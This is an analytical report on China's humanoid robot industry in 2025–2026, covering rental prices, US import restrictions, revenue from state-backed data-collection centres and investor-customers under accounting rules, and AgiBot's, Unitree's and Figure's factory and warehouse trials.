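Gasgoo also reports that AgiBot has placed 100 half-size X2 robots in ASDA stores as shopping guides. They move between shelves, checkouts and product displays, and work more than ten hours a day. ASDA is the name of a British supermarket chain, but Gasgoo does not say which country the stores are in, how many there are, or whether the retailer bought the robots, rented them or is trying them out.

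Chimelong and ASDA together account for about 400 robots. Counterpoint counted about 4,300 in service and guidance in the first half, so most such robots must work in much smaller groups. A shop with one robot at the door can easily remove it if shoppers lose interest, whereas Chimelong has rebuilt a park around its robots. Small buyers may therefore be less likely to order again.

### Leasing

A leasing company buys a robot and charges customers for the time they use it. Renting makes more sense than buying for a shop opening or a company party, since a purchased robot would sit unused for the rest of the year. Leasing also lets a cautious customer try a robot before buying one.

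AgiBot's leasing subsidiary, Qingtianzu, is called SHAREBOT in Counterpoint's English release. It is almost certainly also Botshare, a rental business that started in Shanghai in December 2025, according to The Economist's *China humanoid robotics lead the world leveraging a deep supply chain*. Shops station its robots at their entrances to wave at customers. The article says an AgiBot robot costs more than 100,000 yuan to buy but as little as 2,200 yuan to rent, apparently per day.

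By October, the daily rental rate for one of AgiBot's half-size humanoids was about 45% below its Lunar New Year level. The holiday is a seasonal peak, so the underlying fall is probably smaller. The 2,200 yuan rate reported by The Economist cannot be used to extend this trend, because it was the lowest price on offer early in the year and may be for another model.

As rental rates fall, a robot takes longer to pay for itself. A machine that costs 100,000 yuan earns back its price in about 18 days of hire at the holiday rate of 5,499 yuan a day, 33 days at October's 3,000 yuan, and 45 days at 2,200 yuan, before transport, repairs and staff. These periods are short for equipment, which helps explain why rental businesses bought so many robots. But they include only days when someone hires the robot. At one hire a week, 33 days of hire take nearly eight months, and by then a newer model may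 be cheaper and dance better.

A sale to a leasing company shows only that the company expects to find customers. Even if rental demand holds steady, orders for new robots can fall. Suppose event organisers need 1,000 robots on a busy day this year and 2,000 next year. Leasing companies will buy 1,000 more. If organisers still need 2,000 the year after, the companies will buy only enough to replace worn-out machines. The robot makers' sales would then drop sharply, even though rentals had not fallen.

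Unitree, which warned investors about a fall in rental demand, can record revenue from some distributors before they have found customers for the robots. According to its prospectus, Unitree records revenue from distributors that buy robots outright as soon as they sign for them. For distributors that sell on commission, it waits until they have sold the robots.

Unitree's customers pay quickly, which is somewhat reassuring. At the end of 2025, they owed it 62 million yuan, or 3.64% of the year's revenue, so Unitree was not pushing large numbers of robots onto distributors and rental businesses on credit. Those customers could still have bought too many with their own money.

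AgiBot is different because it has its own leasing company, Qingtianzu. Any rent in AgiBot's group revenue is better evidence of demand than a sale, because customers pay rent only when they use a robot. If AgiBot controls Qingtianzu, it also bears the cost of idle machines. Robots sold to independent rental businesses bring in revenue at once and leave that risk with the buyer. The most useful figures would be the size of Qingtianzu's fleet and the share of days its robots are on hire, but neither Counterpoint nor The Economist gives them.

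### Sales outside China

Unitree earned 43.65% of its main business revenue outside mainland China in 2025, down from 55.74% the year before. Sales outside the mainland more than tripled, but sales within it grew more than fivefold.

| Unitree's main business revenue | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside mainland China (million yuan) | 88 | 216 | 732 |
| Mainland China (million yuan) | 70 | 172 | 944 |
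| Share from outside | 55.63% | 55.74% | 43.65% |

These figures cover four-legged robots and parts as well as humanoids. Unitree's foreign customers pay mostly in dollars, and exchange-rate changes cost it about 23 million yuan in 2025.

AgiBot has given no comparable share for its first-half revenue. SAG estimates that Chinese customers account for more than 85% of world demand, which would leave, as a rough limit, fewer than 2,900 humanoids for the rest of the world in those six months. If Unitree sold the same share of its humanoids abroad as it did of all its products in 2025, it would account for about 2,600 of these, leaving about 300 for all other makers, including AgiBot.

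That is hard to reconcile with AgiBot's claim of substantial exports. Unitree's humanoids may depend less on foreign customers than its four-legged robots do, or its foreign share may have fallen again in 2026. If neither is true, AgiBot's exports in the first half were very small.

### American restrictions

On 28 July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) restricted foreign-made robots by adding "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that the government considers a security risk. The FCC must authorise most electronic devices before companies can sell them in the United States. The new category covers mobile robots such as humanoids and four-legged machines (FCC, 2026). National security agencies had concluded that foreign governments could take control of such robots remotely or use them to spy on Americans, and that relying on these robots made American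 supply chains vulnerable.

The listing generally blocks authorisation only for new models. Owners can keep using the robots they have, and makers can apply to the Pentagon for an exemption, called conditional approval.

The rule will therefore affect Chinese makers gradually. A company can still sell an approved robot in 2027, but its American customers won't be able to buy the models that replace it. Products in this business age quickly; Unitree released four series of humanoids between August 2023 and May 2026. Laboratories that want the newest hardware would have the most reason to switch to an American supplier, and research is Unitree's largest market for humanoids.

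The rule names no country, though the law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* that it is "widely understood to target technology produced in China". It applies to robots made anywhere outside the United States, so moving production to a third country would not help. UBTech plans to build its first overseas robot factory in Almaty, Kazakhstan, Gasgoo reported in October, and new models made there would face the same restriction as those made in Shenzhen.

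A second measure, the GUARD Act, would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoid robots from countries that the United States regards as adversaries. The commission's rule does not cover military purchases. The House of Representatives passed a defence bill that includes the act on 22 July, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). The House vote alone does not make the act law, and the ban would apply to only one customer.

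Unitree earned 732 million yuan outside mainland China in 2025, and only part of it is at risk from American rules. Those rules do not restrict sales in Europe, which a person familiar with AgiBot singled out as a source of that company's growth. Unitree also spends about a fifth of its materials outlay on imported parts, and it warned investors that tighter American export controls could disrupt that supply.

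## How much revenue comes from data-collection centres and business partners?

AgiBot's two best-documented contracts with data-collection centres that it partly owns come to about 4% of its 2025 revenue. The true share is probably higher, because at least 30 centres use its robots or plan to. Other makers seem to depend more on centres, which accounted for about 59% of the value of UBTech's orders in 2025 and at least 31% of Leju's revenue. There is no published total for AgiBot's sales to its own investors, but one investor's order is worth several hundred million yuan.

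### How the arrangement works

A chatbot can learn from text on the internet, but there is no comparable store of data on how to grip a glass or fold a shirt. Robot companies have to record it, and in China many do so through joint companies with local governments. 白 and National Business Daily's *机器人商业订单被指虚假繁荣* (2026) describe the usual steps:

1. A robot maker and a local government or state-owned investor set up a joint company, in which the maker often takes a small stake.
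2. The joint company buys robots from the maker, which records the sale as revenue.
3. Staff guide the robots through tasks by teleoperation (controlling them from a distance, often with a headset and hand controllers) and record the movements.
4. The maker buys some of the data back, to train its own AI or to resell.

About four-fifths of China's data-collection centres have state backing, according to The Economist's *China is spending big on training thousands of expensive but dim humanoid robots*. Local officials can report a new high-tech project, the maker ships robots and the centre has a buyer for its data, even if no customer wants a robot to do a job.

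The centres' weak point is the price of their data. Corey Chan of HSBC told The Economist that an hour of training costs 500 to 700 yuan. One reason is that eight hours of work yield only about three hours of useful data. In *数采商眼里的具身智能* (2026), from the business magazine Caijing, a pseudonymous data dealer described centres that spent 500 to 1,000 yuan per hour, offered the data for a few hundred yuan and still found no buyer.

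Different makers' robots record data in different formats, so a centre can't easily sell its data to rivals of the company that supplied its robots, which gives the supplier a strong bargaining position. The dealer said makers can delay promised data purchases or renegotiate the price after the centre has already paid for its machines and staff.

Most of the resulting loss falls on the public partner. A maker with a 15% stake bears 15% of the joint company's losses, but it earns its profit on the robots when it sells them. TMTPost's *当地方政府成为机器人的第一大客户* (2026) describes the centres as a subsidy that governments pay through purchase orders instead of cash. That seems fair for any centre that can't cover its costs by selling data.

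### The Hubei and Zhuhai contracts

AgiBot owns 15% of the company that ordered robots for the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Centre, the Wuhan site that The Economist visited. In September 2025, AgiBot bid 31.02 million yuan to supply and install the robots and ranked first among the bidders. In January 2026, the centre agreed to sell AgiBot several thousand hours of data on tasks such as picking up cups and folding clothes.

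白 reports that AgiBot paid several hundred yuan per hour. At 500 yuan, 5,000 hours would cost 2.5 million yuan, or 8% of the robot bid. Even 9,000 hours at 900 yuan would cost 8.1 million yuan, or 26%. Most of the money for the robots therefore did not return to the centre through this deal, though later purchases could return more.

Bai also calls the data price suspiciously high and above the industry average. However, the same article gives a market range of 500 to 1,000 yuan for an hour of usable data recorded with robots, so several hundred yuan looks ordinary or even cheap. It is high only compared with the price of data that people record without robots.

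The Zhuhai contract is smaller, but AgiBot has closer ties to the buyer. In July 2025, AgiBot won an order for 12.74 million yuan of robots for data collection and performances. AgiBot owns 30% of the buyer. A local holding company that is also an AgiBot shareholder owns another 40%, according to *当机器人开始说“真话”，智元们调整叙述逻辑* (Evin, 2026), a column on the technology site DoNews. There is no report of a data purchase from the Zhuhai centre.

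### What the accounting rules allow

AgiBot's group revenue would exclude these sales if AgiBot controlled the buyers. Stakes of 15% and 30% are normally too small to give it control, although an agreement with the other shareholders could do so.

IAS 28, the international accounting standard for associates and joint ventures, covers companies that an investor can influence but not control. The normal threshold for "significant influence" is 20% of the votes, but a board seat, large transactions between the two companies or the supply of essential technical information can be evidence of it at a smaller stake. AgiBot sells robots to the Hubei company and buys data from it, so auditors might find significant influence despite AgiBot's 15% stake.

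An investor with significant influence over a company (an associate) usually records the full revenue from a sale to that company, but must hold back its own share of the profit and release it gradually as the associate uses the goods. The table applies this rule to the two contracts, assuming that the prices include 13% value-added tax and that AgiBot's gross margin is 40%. The margin is only illustrative because AgiBot has not published one.

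| Million yuan | Hubei | Zhuhai |
|---|---|---|
| AgiBot's stake in the buyer | 15% | 30% |
| Contract price | 31.0 | 12.7 |
| Revenue, without tax | 27.4 | 11.3 |
| Gross profit at an assumed 40% margin | 11.0 | 4.5 |
| Profit AgiBot has to hold back | 1.6, or none without significant influence | 1.4 |

IAS 28 therefore reduces profit but usually not revenue. AgiBot gave only a revenue figure for the first half of 2026, so that figure could include the full value of sales to associates.

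Payments to a customer can reduce revenue under IFRS 15, the international standard on revenue. Suppose a maker sells robots for 10 million yuan and agrees to buy data from the same customer for 2 million. If the data have a market value of 2 million, the purchase is separate from the sale and the maker's revenue is 10 million. If the data are worth only 1.5 million, the extra 500,000 yuan is in effect a discount on the robots, and revenue falls to 9.5 million. If the data's value cannot be estimated, the maker has to deduct the whole 2 million.

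An auditor would need to know whether AgiBot and the Hubei centre negotiated the two deals together and what comparable data sold for in January. Any adjustment would probably be small. If AgiBot bought 5,000 hours of data for 300 yuan an hour more than they were worth, its revenue would fall by 1.5 million yuan, or about 5% of the contract. Even deducting the full 8.1 million yuan from the expensive example above would reduce AgiBot's 2025 revenue by less than 1%.

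IFRS 15 also lets a company record revenue from goods only once the customer has control of them. Caijing's dealer described a deal that would fail this test, in which the dealer's company and a robot maker signed contracts worth several million yuan, one side buying hardware and the other data. Neither delivered anything, but each paid the other and both could report revenue. Caijing did not name the companies, and TMTPost pointed out in October that no regulator or auditor had confirmed the account.

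Chapter 18C of Hong Kong's listing rules requires a specialist technology company's revenue to have commercial substance. A company that already sells its products must have had at least HK$250 million (about 215 million yuan) of such revenue in its latest audited year. 白 argues that orders from data-collection centres are at risk because the money does not come from independent customers.

AgiBot would meet the minimum revenue requirement even if auditors removed three-quarters of its 2025 revenue of 1.05 billion yuan. A ruling against sales to centres would therefore affect AgiBot's valuation more than its eligibility. A sale is also hard to dismiss as a paper transaction if the centre has received, paid for and used the robots, even if the centre is a partner.

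### Shao Tianlan's criticism and the replies

The arrangement became the subject of a public dispute on 9 September 2026. Shao Tianlan, the founder of the robotics company Mech-Mind, attacked it in posts on the messaging app WeChat over two days. Shao wrote that some famous, highly valued humanoid makers in Beijing and Shanghai used data-collection centres and deals with local governments, investors and suppliers to create false and unsustainable revenue. Shao called the practice neither legal nor moral, as reported in *机器人行业爆发口水战* (鞭牛士, 2026), and named one company, Galbot, in the comments.

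Shao charged that the revenue was false and that it could not last. The first charge needs evidence about particular contracts, and the published accounts of the posts include none. The second follows from how the centres work. A centre that buys 100 robots this year does not need another 100 next year, so a maker that sold to five centres in one year has to find five new ones to keep its sales level, and ten to double them. Shao also warned that a company that inflates its revenue before listing has to report even more the year after.

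Shao also had a commercial interest in the criticism. Mech-Mind competes with companies such as Galbot for investors' money, and doubts about their revenue could make its own look better. Mech-Mind had listed in Hong Kong on 1 September, and by 15 September its shares were about 20% below their offer price. Shao's interest is a reason to want evidence for the criticism, but it doesn't make the criticism wrong.

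Galbot replied on 10 September that it would not join a pointless war of words. It said its robots had worked in factories, shops and pharmacies for two years, but it did not answer Shao directly. An unsigned document about Galbot's planned listing then spread online, according to *邵天兰掀桌，银河通用报警* (字母榜, 2026). *银河通用* (每经网, 2026) reported that on 12 September Galbot called the online rumours about the company and its managers untrue and said it had reported them to the police. Galbot's statement did not specify which rumours. Neither reply gave the share of Galbot's revenue that comes from centres or partners, which readers would need to check Shao's claim.

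Jin Ge, chief executive of the robot maker Lingyu, defended the arrangement in *估值泡沫还是真实需求？* (2026), an investigation by the newspaper STAR Market Daily. Jin compared it to contract farming, in which a buyer agrees in advance to take a farmer's crop. At nearly all centres, Jin said, a state-owned company pays for the equipment, uses cheap local labour and sells the data to the robot maker for less than the market price. Jin regards a deal as fake only if the maker pays a high price for useless data to inflate its accounts. Centres take nearly half of Lingyu's robots, so Jin has a strong interest in defending them.

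Jiang Zheyuan, founder of the humanoid maker Noetix, applies a stricter test. Jiang considers an order real if the customer buys robots to collect data, but not if the customer also requires the maker to buy the data back. Noetix had received no orders from data-collection centres in 2026, so this test excludes none of its own orders for that year.

IFRS 15 is closer to Jin's test. A robot maker's promise to buy data from a centre does not cancel the sale, but any amount it pays above the data's fair value reduces the revenue. Jiang's test is more useful for predicting future sales. A centre that insists on a buy-back probably doubts that it can find other customers for its data, and it is unlikely to order more robots unless the maker promises to buy even more data.

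Guizhou province's big-data bureau estimated in July that China had about 500,000 hours of usable real-world robot data and that commercial use would require tens of millions. The Economist cites an estimate of 100 million hours, which would cost 50 to 70 billion yuan at Chan's hourly figure. However, in Yicai's *具身赛道“遮羞布”被揭开* (2026), a robot company employee said that officials who once knew little about the subject had since found some of their earlier data to be useless. The same employee and others in the industry still thought the centres had value at this early stage.

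### How large are these sales?

The published figures for the three makers measure different things.

| Maker | What the figure covers | Million yuan | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | two contracts with buyers it partly owns, 2025 | 43.8 | about 4% of 2025 revenue |
| UBTech | six orders from data-collection centres, October–December 2025 | 829 | about 59% of the value of 2025 orders |
| Leju | sales of its Kuavo humanoids for data collection, 2025 | 79.9 | 44.94% of Kuavo revenue |

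AgiBot's 4% includes only public tenders by two companies in which it has a stake, while the other figures cover centres whether or not the maker owns part of them. The 4% therefore doesn't show that AgiBot depends less on centres than UBTech or Leju does. It may also slightly overstate the two contracts' share of revenue, which is 3.7% when value-added tax is excluded from the contracts.

白 reports that Caijing found more than a dozen state-backed projects that AgiBot had won directly or indirectly, several worth over 10 million yuan. Interact Analysis counted at least 30 centres, including planned ones, that use AgiBot's robots, about twice as many as for Leju, which came second.

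If each of those 30 centres bought as much as the average of the Hubei and Zhuhai centres, AgiBot would receive about 580 million yuan excluding tax. That is 19% of its revenue from January 2025 to June 2026, if the reported totals are right. This rough estimate is probably high, because some of the centres aren't open yet and large contracts are more likely to be reported. But at least 13 of the 64 centres that Interact Analysis counted as operating had 100 robots or more, so a few very large orders could raise the total. The estimate also includes centres in which AgiBot has no stake, so sales to related parties would be a smaller share of revenue.

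UBTech's orders are much larger. It won contracts worth 264 million yuan for a centre in Fangchenggang, Guangxi, and 143 million yuan for one in Jiujiang, Jiangxi. 白 reports that of UBTech's 11 orders above 10 million yuan in 2025, seven were for data-collection centres and three were clearly for factories.

The 59% is a share of UBTech's orders, not its sales. If UBTech had delivered all six orders by June 2026, it would have received about 734 million yuan in revenue from them, excluding tax. That is roughly half of its combined revenue from full-size humanoids in 2025 and the first half of 2026. UBTech's humanoid revenue fell 25% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. Such a fall would be expected if centres placed large orders once and then stopped, although seasonality may also explain it.

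Leju's 79.9 million yuan is 44.94% of the revenue from its Kuavo humanoids and about 31% of its total revenue of 258 million yuan. The 44.94% is often misread as a share of total revenue. Leju's largest customer, the Beijing Shijingshan Industrial Development Company, accounted for 33.4 million yuan, or 12.94% of the total. Leju was still carrying out an 82.95 million yuan contract with this customer. According to TMTPost, the district government controls both the customer and a fund that owns shares in Leju.

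Those links are public because Leju had to publish a prospectus. TMTPost praises Leju for letting investors see its largest customer and judge the relationship. AgiBot may get a smaller share of its revenue from such sales, but it has not published the figures needed to check.

### Investors who are also customers

AgiBot may earn more from sales to its investors and suppliers than from sales to the data-collection centres it partly owns. Most of its investors reportedly also buy its robots. Some investors and partners told reporters that they bought robots to secure cooperation or orders from AgiBot. The largest contract of this kind was worth more than 100 million yuan, more than twice the combined value of the Hubei and Zhuhai contracts.

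Longcheer, which makes electronics for other brands, is the clearest case of a business partner that is also a customer. It invested in AgiBot and in October 2025 placed the framework order for about 1,000 wheeled G2 robots. A framework order sets the terms and the expected quantity, but AgiBot earns revenue only as it delivers. The press reports don't include delivery figures from either company, so it is unclear how much of the order was in AgiBot's first-half revenue. 白 lists Longcheer among AgiBot's "real external customers" without accounting for Longcheer's stake in the company.

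A shareholder can still be a real customer. Longcheer, an AgiBot investor, has put G2 robots to work on a tablet production line. The carmakers BYD and SAIC are also investors and have obvious uses for robots that can do factory work. A manufacturer that expects to use many robots has good reasons to buy a stake in the supplier, such as early access to new models and a say in their design. A shareholder also pays the full price of each robot but owns only part of AgiBot, so it gets back little of AgiBot's profit on the sale.

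AgiBot's high valuation complicates this argument. AgiBot said on 1 December that investors had valued it at more than 60 billion yuan, according to Yicai's *从汽车到医疗器械领域* (2026). That is about 15 times its annualised first-half revenue. If investors kept applying that multiple, each extra yuan of revenue would add 15 yuan to AgiBot's value. A shareholder with 7% would then gain about one yuan on paper for every yuan it spent on AgiBot's robots, even if it never used them. This gives investors a motive to buy robots they don't need, but it isn't evidence that any have done so.

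A supplier that sells motors to AgiBot might buy a few robots to keep its contract. If AgiBot then paid more than the market price for the motors, IFRS 15 would require it to deduct the difference from its robot revenue, just as with overpriced data. If the motor price were fair, AgiBot would count the full robot sale as revenue, though the supplier might never order again.

Evidence of use can separate these cases. Tang Jincao, chairman of the investment firm Shuimu Capital, told STAR Market Daily that investors now check how long robots are switched on, how much electricity they use and how often they need repairs. They also trace who paid and whether the buyer has ties to shareholders. Tang sets no limit on the share of revenue from data-collection centres, but sees a warning sign in the combination of very fast growth, customers close to the investors, idle machines and data that the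 maker buys back.

A Hong Kong listing would make some of these sales public. A draft prospectus from March 2026 shows what the exchange requires when a company sells to a major shareholder, in this case Han's Laser. The company listed its annual sales to Han's Laser, including 16.07 million yuan in 2024, and proposed caps of 30 million yuan for 2026 and 60 million yuan for 2028. It also asked the exchange to waive the usual requirements to announce these sales and get independent shareholders' approval.

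These rules apply mainly to directors, to shareholders with at least 10% and to companies closely tied to them, so they would not cover every AgiBot partner. Many of AgiBot's investors probably own less than 10%. A joint company does not fall under the rules just because AgiBot owns part of it, but the Zhuhai buyer might if its 40% owner has a large enough stake in AgiBot. The accounting standards separately require AgiBot to disclose transactions with its associates.

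### The Beijing centre and data recorded without robots

Beijing's first humanoid training centre opened in March 2025 in Shougang Park, a former steelworks, with plans for 108 robots and ten mock work settings. The Shijingshan district government expected it to help create a market for robot data services worth 5 billion yuan within three years. The centre stopped operating in August 2026, and its operator, the robot company Realman, removed its machines.

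The two sides explained the closure differently. Zhongguancun Tongli, the company leading the project, told Yicai that Realman's data were not accurate enough and that its teleoperation method did not suit the centre's plans. Realman said the centre had proved the basic method but was still a laboratory setting, and that Realman was moving its robots to real workplaces, where people would control them remotely. People in the industry also told Yicai that Realman and the local government had disagreed over their cooperation.

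Realman took its robots away when it left, so it does not seem to have sold them to the centre and bought back the data. The case is better evidence about the value of the data, because Zhongguancun Tongli said that income from data was too low for what the centre cost to run, and that it could not verify Realman's claim to have sold some data. TMTPost treats the closure as the result of a mistaken choice of technology and does not suggest misconduct.

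The centre reopened in September with far fewer robots. Most of its staff now wear motion-capture suits or other recording equipment, and cameras record their movements in detail and in three dimensions. Leju's robots belong to the project's second phase.

Much of the industry has moved in the same direction since the second half of 2025, with people wearing cameras or sensor gloves, or holding grippers like a robot's, while they do ordinary work. The dealer quoted by Caijing said the price of plain video from a single head-mounted camera had fallen to 15 to 20 yuan per hour. An hour of data recorded with a robot costs at least 25 times as much. AgiBot's data subsidiary, Maniformer, launched a platform on 23 September that pays members of the public to record their work.

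The Economist notes that video of people is less useful for training robots because human limbs move differently, and someone has to label each movement. Centres with real robots will therefore still have some role, especially for tasks that depend on force and touch. But developers who can get most of their training data from cheap video will buy fewer robots to collect the rest.

Even without competition from cheap video, the market for data-collection robots is limited. TMTPost estimates that 21,200 robots could record about ten million hours of useful data in a year. That is slightly fewer robots than makers shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, by Counterpoint's count. If developers need 100 million hours, recording it all in a year would take ten times as many robots, but they could spread the work over several years and reuse the same machines.

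A pause could come sooner. The dealer cited by Caijing expects robot makers to hold hundreds of thousands of hours of data by the end of 2026 and then spend three to six months cleaning the data and training models. New purchases could stop during those months, and centres that can't sell their data have little reason to order more robots.

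## What work can the robots do, and does it pay?

Humanoid robots can repeat a few simple factory jobs for days at a time, but engineers have to train them for each new job, and people still have to stand by. In the best documented case, at Longcheer's tablet plant in Nanchang, AgiBot reported a success rate of 99.99% over six days. At plausible costs, such a robot would take about eight years to pay for itself if it worked one shift a day and each person looked after three robots. With two shifts a day and ten robots per person, it would take about two years.

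### Four ways to control a humanoid

| Method | How it works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Learned balance | a neural network, usually trained by trial and error in simulation, adjusts the joints many times a second | keeps the robot upright but does not choose what to do |
| Scripted routine | the robot repeats movements that engineers set in advance | fails if an object is not where the script expects it |
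| Teleoperation | a person steers the robot from a distance | takes up a person's time |
| Vision-language-action model | an AI model turns camera images and an instruction into movements | unreliable in unfamiliar settings |

Most humanoids combine these methods. *Fiatlux* (2026) tests whether a simulated Unitree G1, which has 29 joints, can climb a ladder and replace a light bulb. Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 model uses visual input to set targets for the arms. It can't control the legs directly, so it sends general commands for direction, height and posture to a second program, which works out the leg and waist movements 50 times a second.

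To dance, a robot only needs to follow a recorded sequence while its balance controller corrects for small slips. Peng Zhihui said at AgiBot's Innovation Day that many dancing robots imitate blindly, according to *具身下半场怎么打？* (2026), on the technology site Leiphone.

### From camera image to movement

Unitree released a model for handling objects, UnifoLM-WLA-1.0, on 10 September 2026. WLA stands for world-language-action. It does the job of a vision-language-action model, with an added step that predicts how the scene will change. It has 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, which is small by the standards of chatbots. *宇树开源了新大脑，机器人开始先预判再动手* (2026), an article on iFeng, explains the design, which works roughly as follows:

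1. Cameras on the robot's head and wrists supply images, and a person gives an instruction, such as to fold a towel.
2. A reasoning module finds the objects and works out where they are in relation to each other.
3. The model predicts which parts of the scene the action will change. For the towel, these are the towel itself and the patch of table underneath it.
4. It plans the movement in three parts: the position of the hands, the finger joints and the lower body.
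5. A final module, the "action expert", turns the result into continuous commands for the robot's joints.

The prediction step saves computing power. Some rival designs generate a full video of the future, including walls and furniture that won't move. Unitree instead compared pairs of video frames, picked out the areas that had changed and compressed them into a short series of codes. The model learned to predict those codes from the earlier frame and the task.

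Unitree also turned movements into codes called tokens, so that the model could learn them much as a chatbot learns words. For each of the three parts, software replaces a stretch of movement with the closest match from a learned list, then uses further lists to correct the remaining error. The three sets of tokens share the same time steps, so the model can learn, for example, to bend the knees as the hand reaches down.

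The reasoning module started from Alibaba's open model Qwen3-VL-4B and trained on more than 5 million examples of tasks such as pointing to an object or judging distances. The full model then trained on about 2,500 hours of data from real robots. Some of that data came from a public collection of more than 500 hours in which people steered G1 robots around real homes.

Unitree says the single model can do 64 tasks, 54 at a table and 10 involving the whole body. In one video, a G1 picks up a bottle, drops it into a rubbish bag, carries the bag to a pedal bin, opens the bin with its foot and puts the bag in. This sequence is hard because a mistake at any step ruins the rest. But Unitree tested all 64 tasks on its own G1. The videos do not show how many attempts failed, and at least one video plays at double speed.

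Training data is scarce compared with what the industry thinks it needs. In July, Yao Maoqing, who runs AgiBot's embodied AI business, estimated that robots would need about 100 million hours of data before they could follow open-ended instructions straight out of the box, according to 董 in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！* That is 40,000 times what Unitree used. Even then, Yao expects a basic success rate of only 70% to 80% on common tasks. Yao also chairs Maniformer, AgiBot's data subsidiary, which is a commercial reason to give a high estimate.

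### Why good dancers can be bad at handling objects

At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot called Tiangong ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. In another contest, robots had five minutes to stack blocks, pick up beans with tweezers and weigh powder. 中国新闻周刊's *8.86秒！百米跑再破纪录，却端不好一杯水？* (2026) reported that many of them made mistakes in the early rounds when an object's material, softness or angle changed slightly.

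Running and handling objects depend on different information. Running depends mostly on the position and movement of the robot's own body, which sensors in its joints measure directly. Engineers can also simulate a flat floor well, so the robot can practise falling millions of times at little cost. To pick up a cup, a robot has to estimate the cup's weight, grip and contents from a camera image. Small errors in simulated friction or lighting can make a grasp that worked in simulation fail on a real machine.

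Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said at the World Robot Conference in August that, with enough data, many models can succeed up to 100% of the time in a fixed setting, but do much worse after a small change to the objects or surroundings. His remark appears in 金融界's *宇树科技开源人形机器人基础模型，可驱动机器人完成64项全身移动和桌面操作任务* (2026), which is labeled as AI-generated. Published test scores are consistent with his claim. Leading models succeed more than 97% of the time on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, but AgiBot's GO-2 scored only 47.4 on the broader VLABench, according to 虎嗅网's *具身智能等不来自己的“ChatGPT时刻* (2026). The two tests use different tasks, so some of the gap may come from harder tasks rather than unfamiliar ones.

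This also explains why demonstrations are a poor guide to factory performance. An engineer who trains humanoids told 中国新闻周刊 that a team preparing for a trade show usually arrives a day or two early, records a few hundred examples on site and adjusts an existing model. A success rate of 70% or 80% is good enough for a show, but a factory robot that failed that often would stop the line within minutes.

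### AgiBot's robots at the tablet plant

AgiBot's wheeled G2 robots work at the final testing stations at Longcheer, which is both a customer and a shareholder of AgiBot. Each robot picks a tablet off the conveyor, places it in a testing machine with millimetre accuracy, then takes it out and sorts it as good or faulty. The robots started on a secondary line in December 2025 and moved to the main line in March.

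In late June, AgiBot broadcast the work live for six days, from 8 a.m. to 7 p.m. The table lists the source of each figure.

| Measure | Figure | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Working time in the broadcast | over 60 hours | AgiBot |
| Tablets handled | 17,625 | AgiBot |
| Separate operations | 64,828 | AgiBot |
| Time per item | 22.5 seconds | AgiBot |
| Success rate | 99.99% | Yicai, without naming who measured it |
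| Human intervention | one incident described, no total | Yicai |
| Faults fixed since December | about 60 | AgiBot |
| Number of robots | "multiple" | AgiBot, in April |

Nobody independent of the two companies appears to have checked the results, although the public could watch the robots work. The 99.99% success rate fits the one fault that Zhang described to Yicai, which accounts for two failures out of 17,625 tablets. A robot lost contact with a testing machine, two tablets ended up stacked together, and a person had to step in. The robot reported the fault, moved to another station and was working again about two minutes later.

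How much work each robot did depends on how many there were. At 22.5 seconds per item, one robot working without a break can handle 160 items an hour, or about 9,600 in 60 hours. Handling 17,625 tablets in that time would therefore take about two robots. If each of the 64,828 operations took 22.5 seconds, the work would take nearly seven robots. The higher number is more likely if each tablet goes through several testing machines.

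In April, AgiBot reported a throughput of up to 310 tablets an hour and a time of 19 to 20 seconds per operation (AGIBOT, 2026). One robot working at that speed would handle fewer than 190 tablets an hour, so the 310 figure probably covers more than one robot. The same release reported over 140 hours of cumulative operation, with less than 4% lost to downtime.

AgiBot says 22.5 seconds is about as fast as a human worker. But Longcheer's head of robotics, Li Long, told Yicai in June that robots needed to match the pace of human workers while staying highly reliable, and called this "the key problem we still need to solve". Li's admission is more believable because Longcheer wants the project to succeed.

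A joint team of engineers spent about seven months finding and fixing the 60 or so faults, which included sensor errors that made robots collide and mismatched communication standards that caused commands to go missing. AgiBot says it connected the robots to the line within 36 hours, but that was only a small part of the work. Li also said that algorithm engineers still have to train the robots for every new job, so a factory that changes products often would have to pay for some of this work again.

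AgiBot planned to have 100 robots at Longcheer by the third quarter. In October it said G2 robots covered the whole tablet testing section and had run stably for more than seven months, but the accounts of the event don't include the number of robots.

### Other factory and warehouse tests

The battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs. The company claims they are 99% reliable and work as fast as humans, according to *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI. The work is harder than loading tablets because the connectors are on cables that twist and sag.

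At 160 items an hour, a robot that succeeds on 99% of items fails about every 38 minutes. At 99.9% it fails about every six hours, and at 99.99% about every 62 hours. One person can therefore look after many more robots at 99.99% than at 99%.

The American company Figure has tested its humanoids on parcels. Rivière and Denain found that, in an hour-long video, the robots handled packages at about a quarter of the speed of an average worker, with a claimed accuracy of 95%. In May 2026, Figure broadcast its robots sorting more than 238,000 parcels. Yicai reports that the broadcast lasted 200 hours, which works out to one parcel every three seconds. This is more plausible than the duration of more than 19 hours reported by 中国新闻周刊, which would mean over three parcels a second.

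Figure's broadcast also showed failures. One robot could not retrieve a parcel that had rolled away, and another stopped for more than ten seconds with both hands raised as if riding a bicycle. Some viewers suspected that people were steering the robots. A live broadcast cannot rule that out, because an operator could be in another room.

### Fewer than 5%?

In August 2026, Zhu Kai, general manager of a humanoid training centre in Beijing's Shijingshan district, said that China had shipped 23,000 humanoids in the first half of the year and that fewer than 5% of them could do practical work on a production line. That would be fewer than 1,150 robots. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported his statement but cited no survey or other source for the percentage, so the figure is best treated as an informed guess.

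Zhu blamed a shortage of good real-world data. This view is widely held, but Zhu's centre produces such data. The centre may be the one in Shijingshan that stopped operating that month.

Counterpoint's estimate that about 2,900 robots went to manufacturing is consistent with Zhu's figure, because factories can also buy robots for trials, inspection rounds or greeting visitors. If both numbers are right, fewer than four in ten of the humanoids sold to manufacturers could do production-line work.

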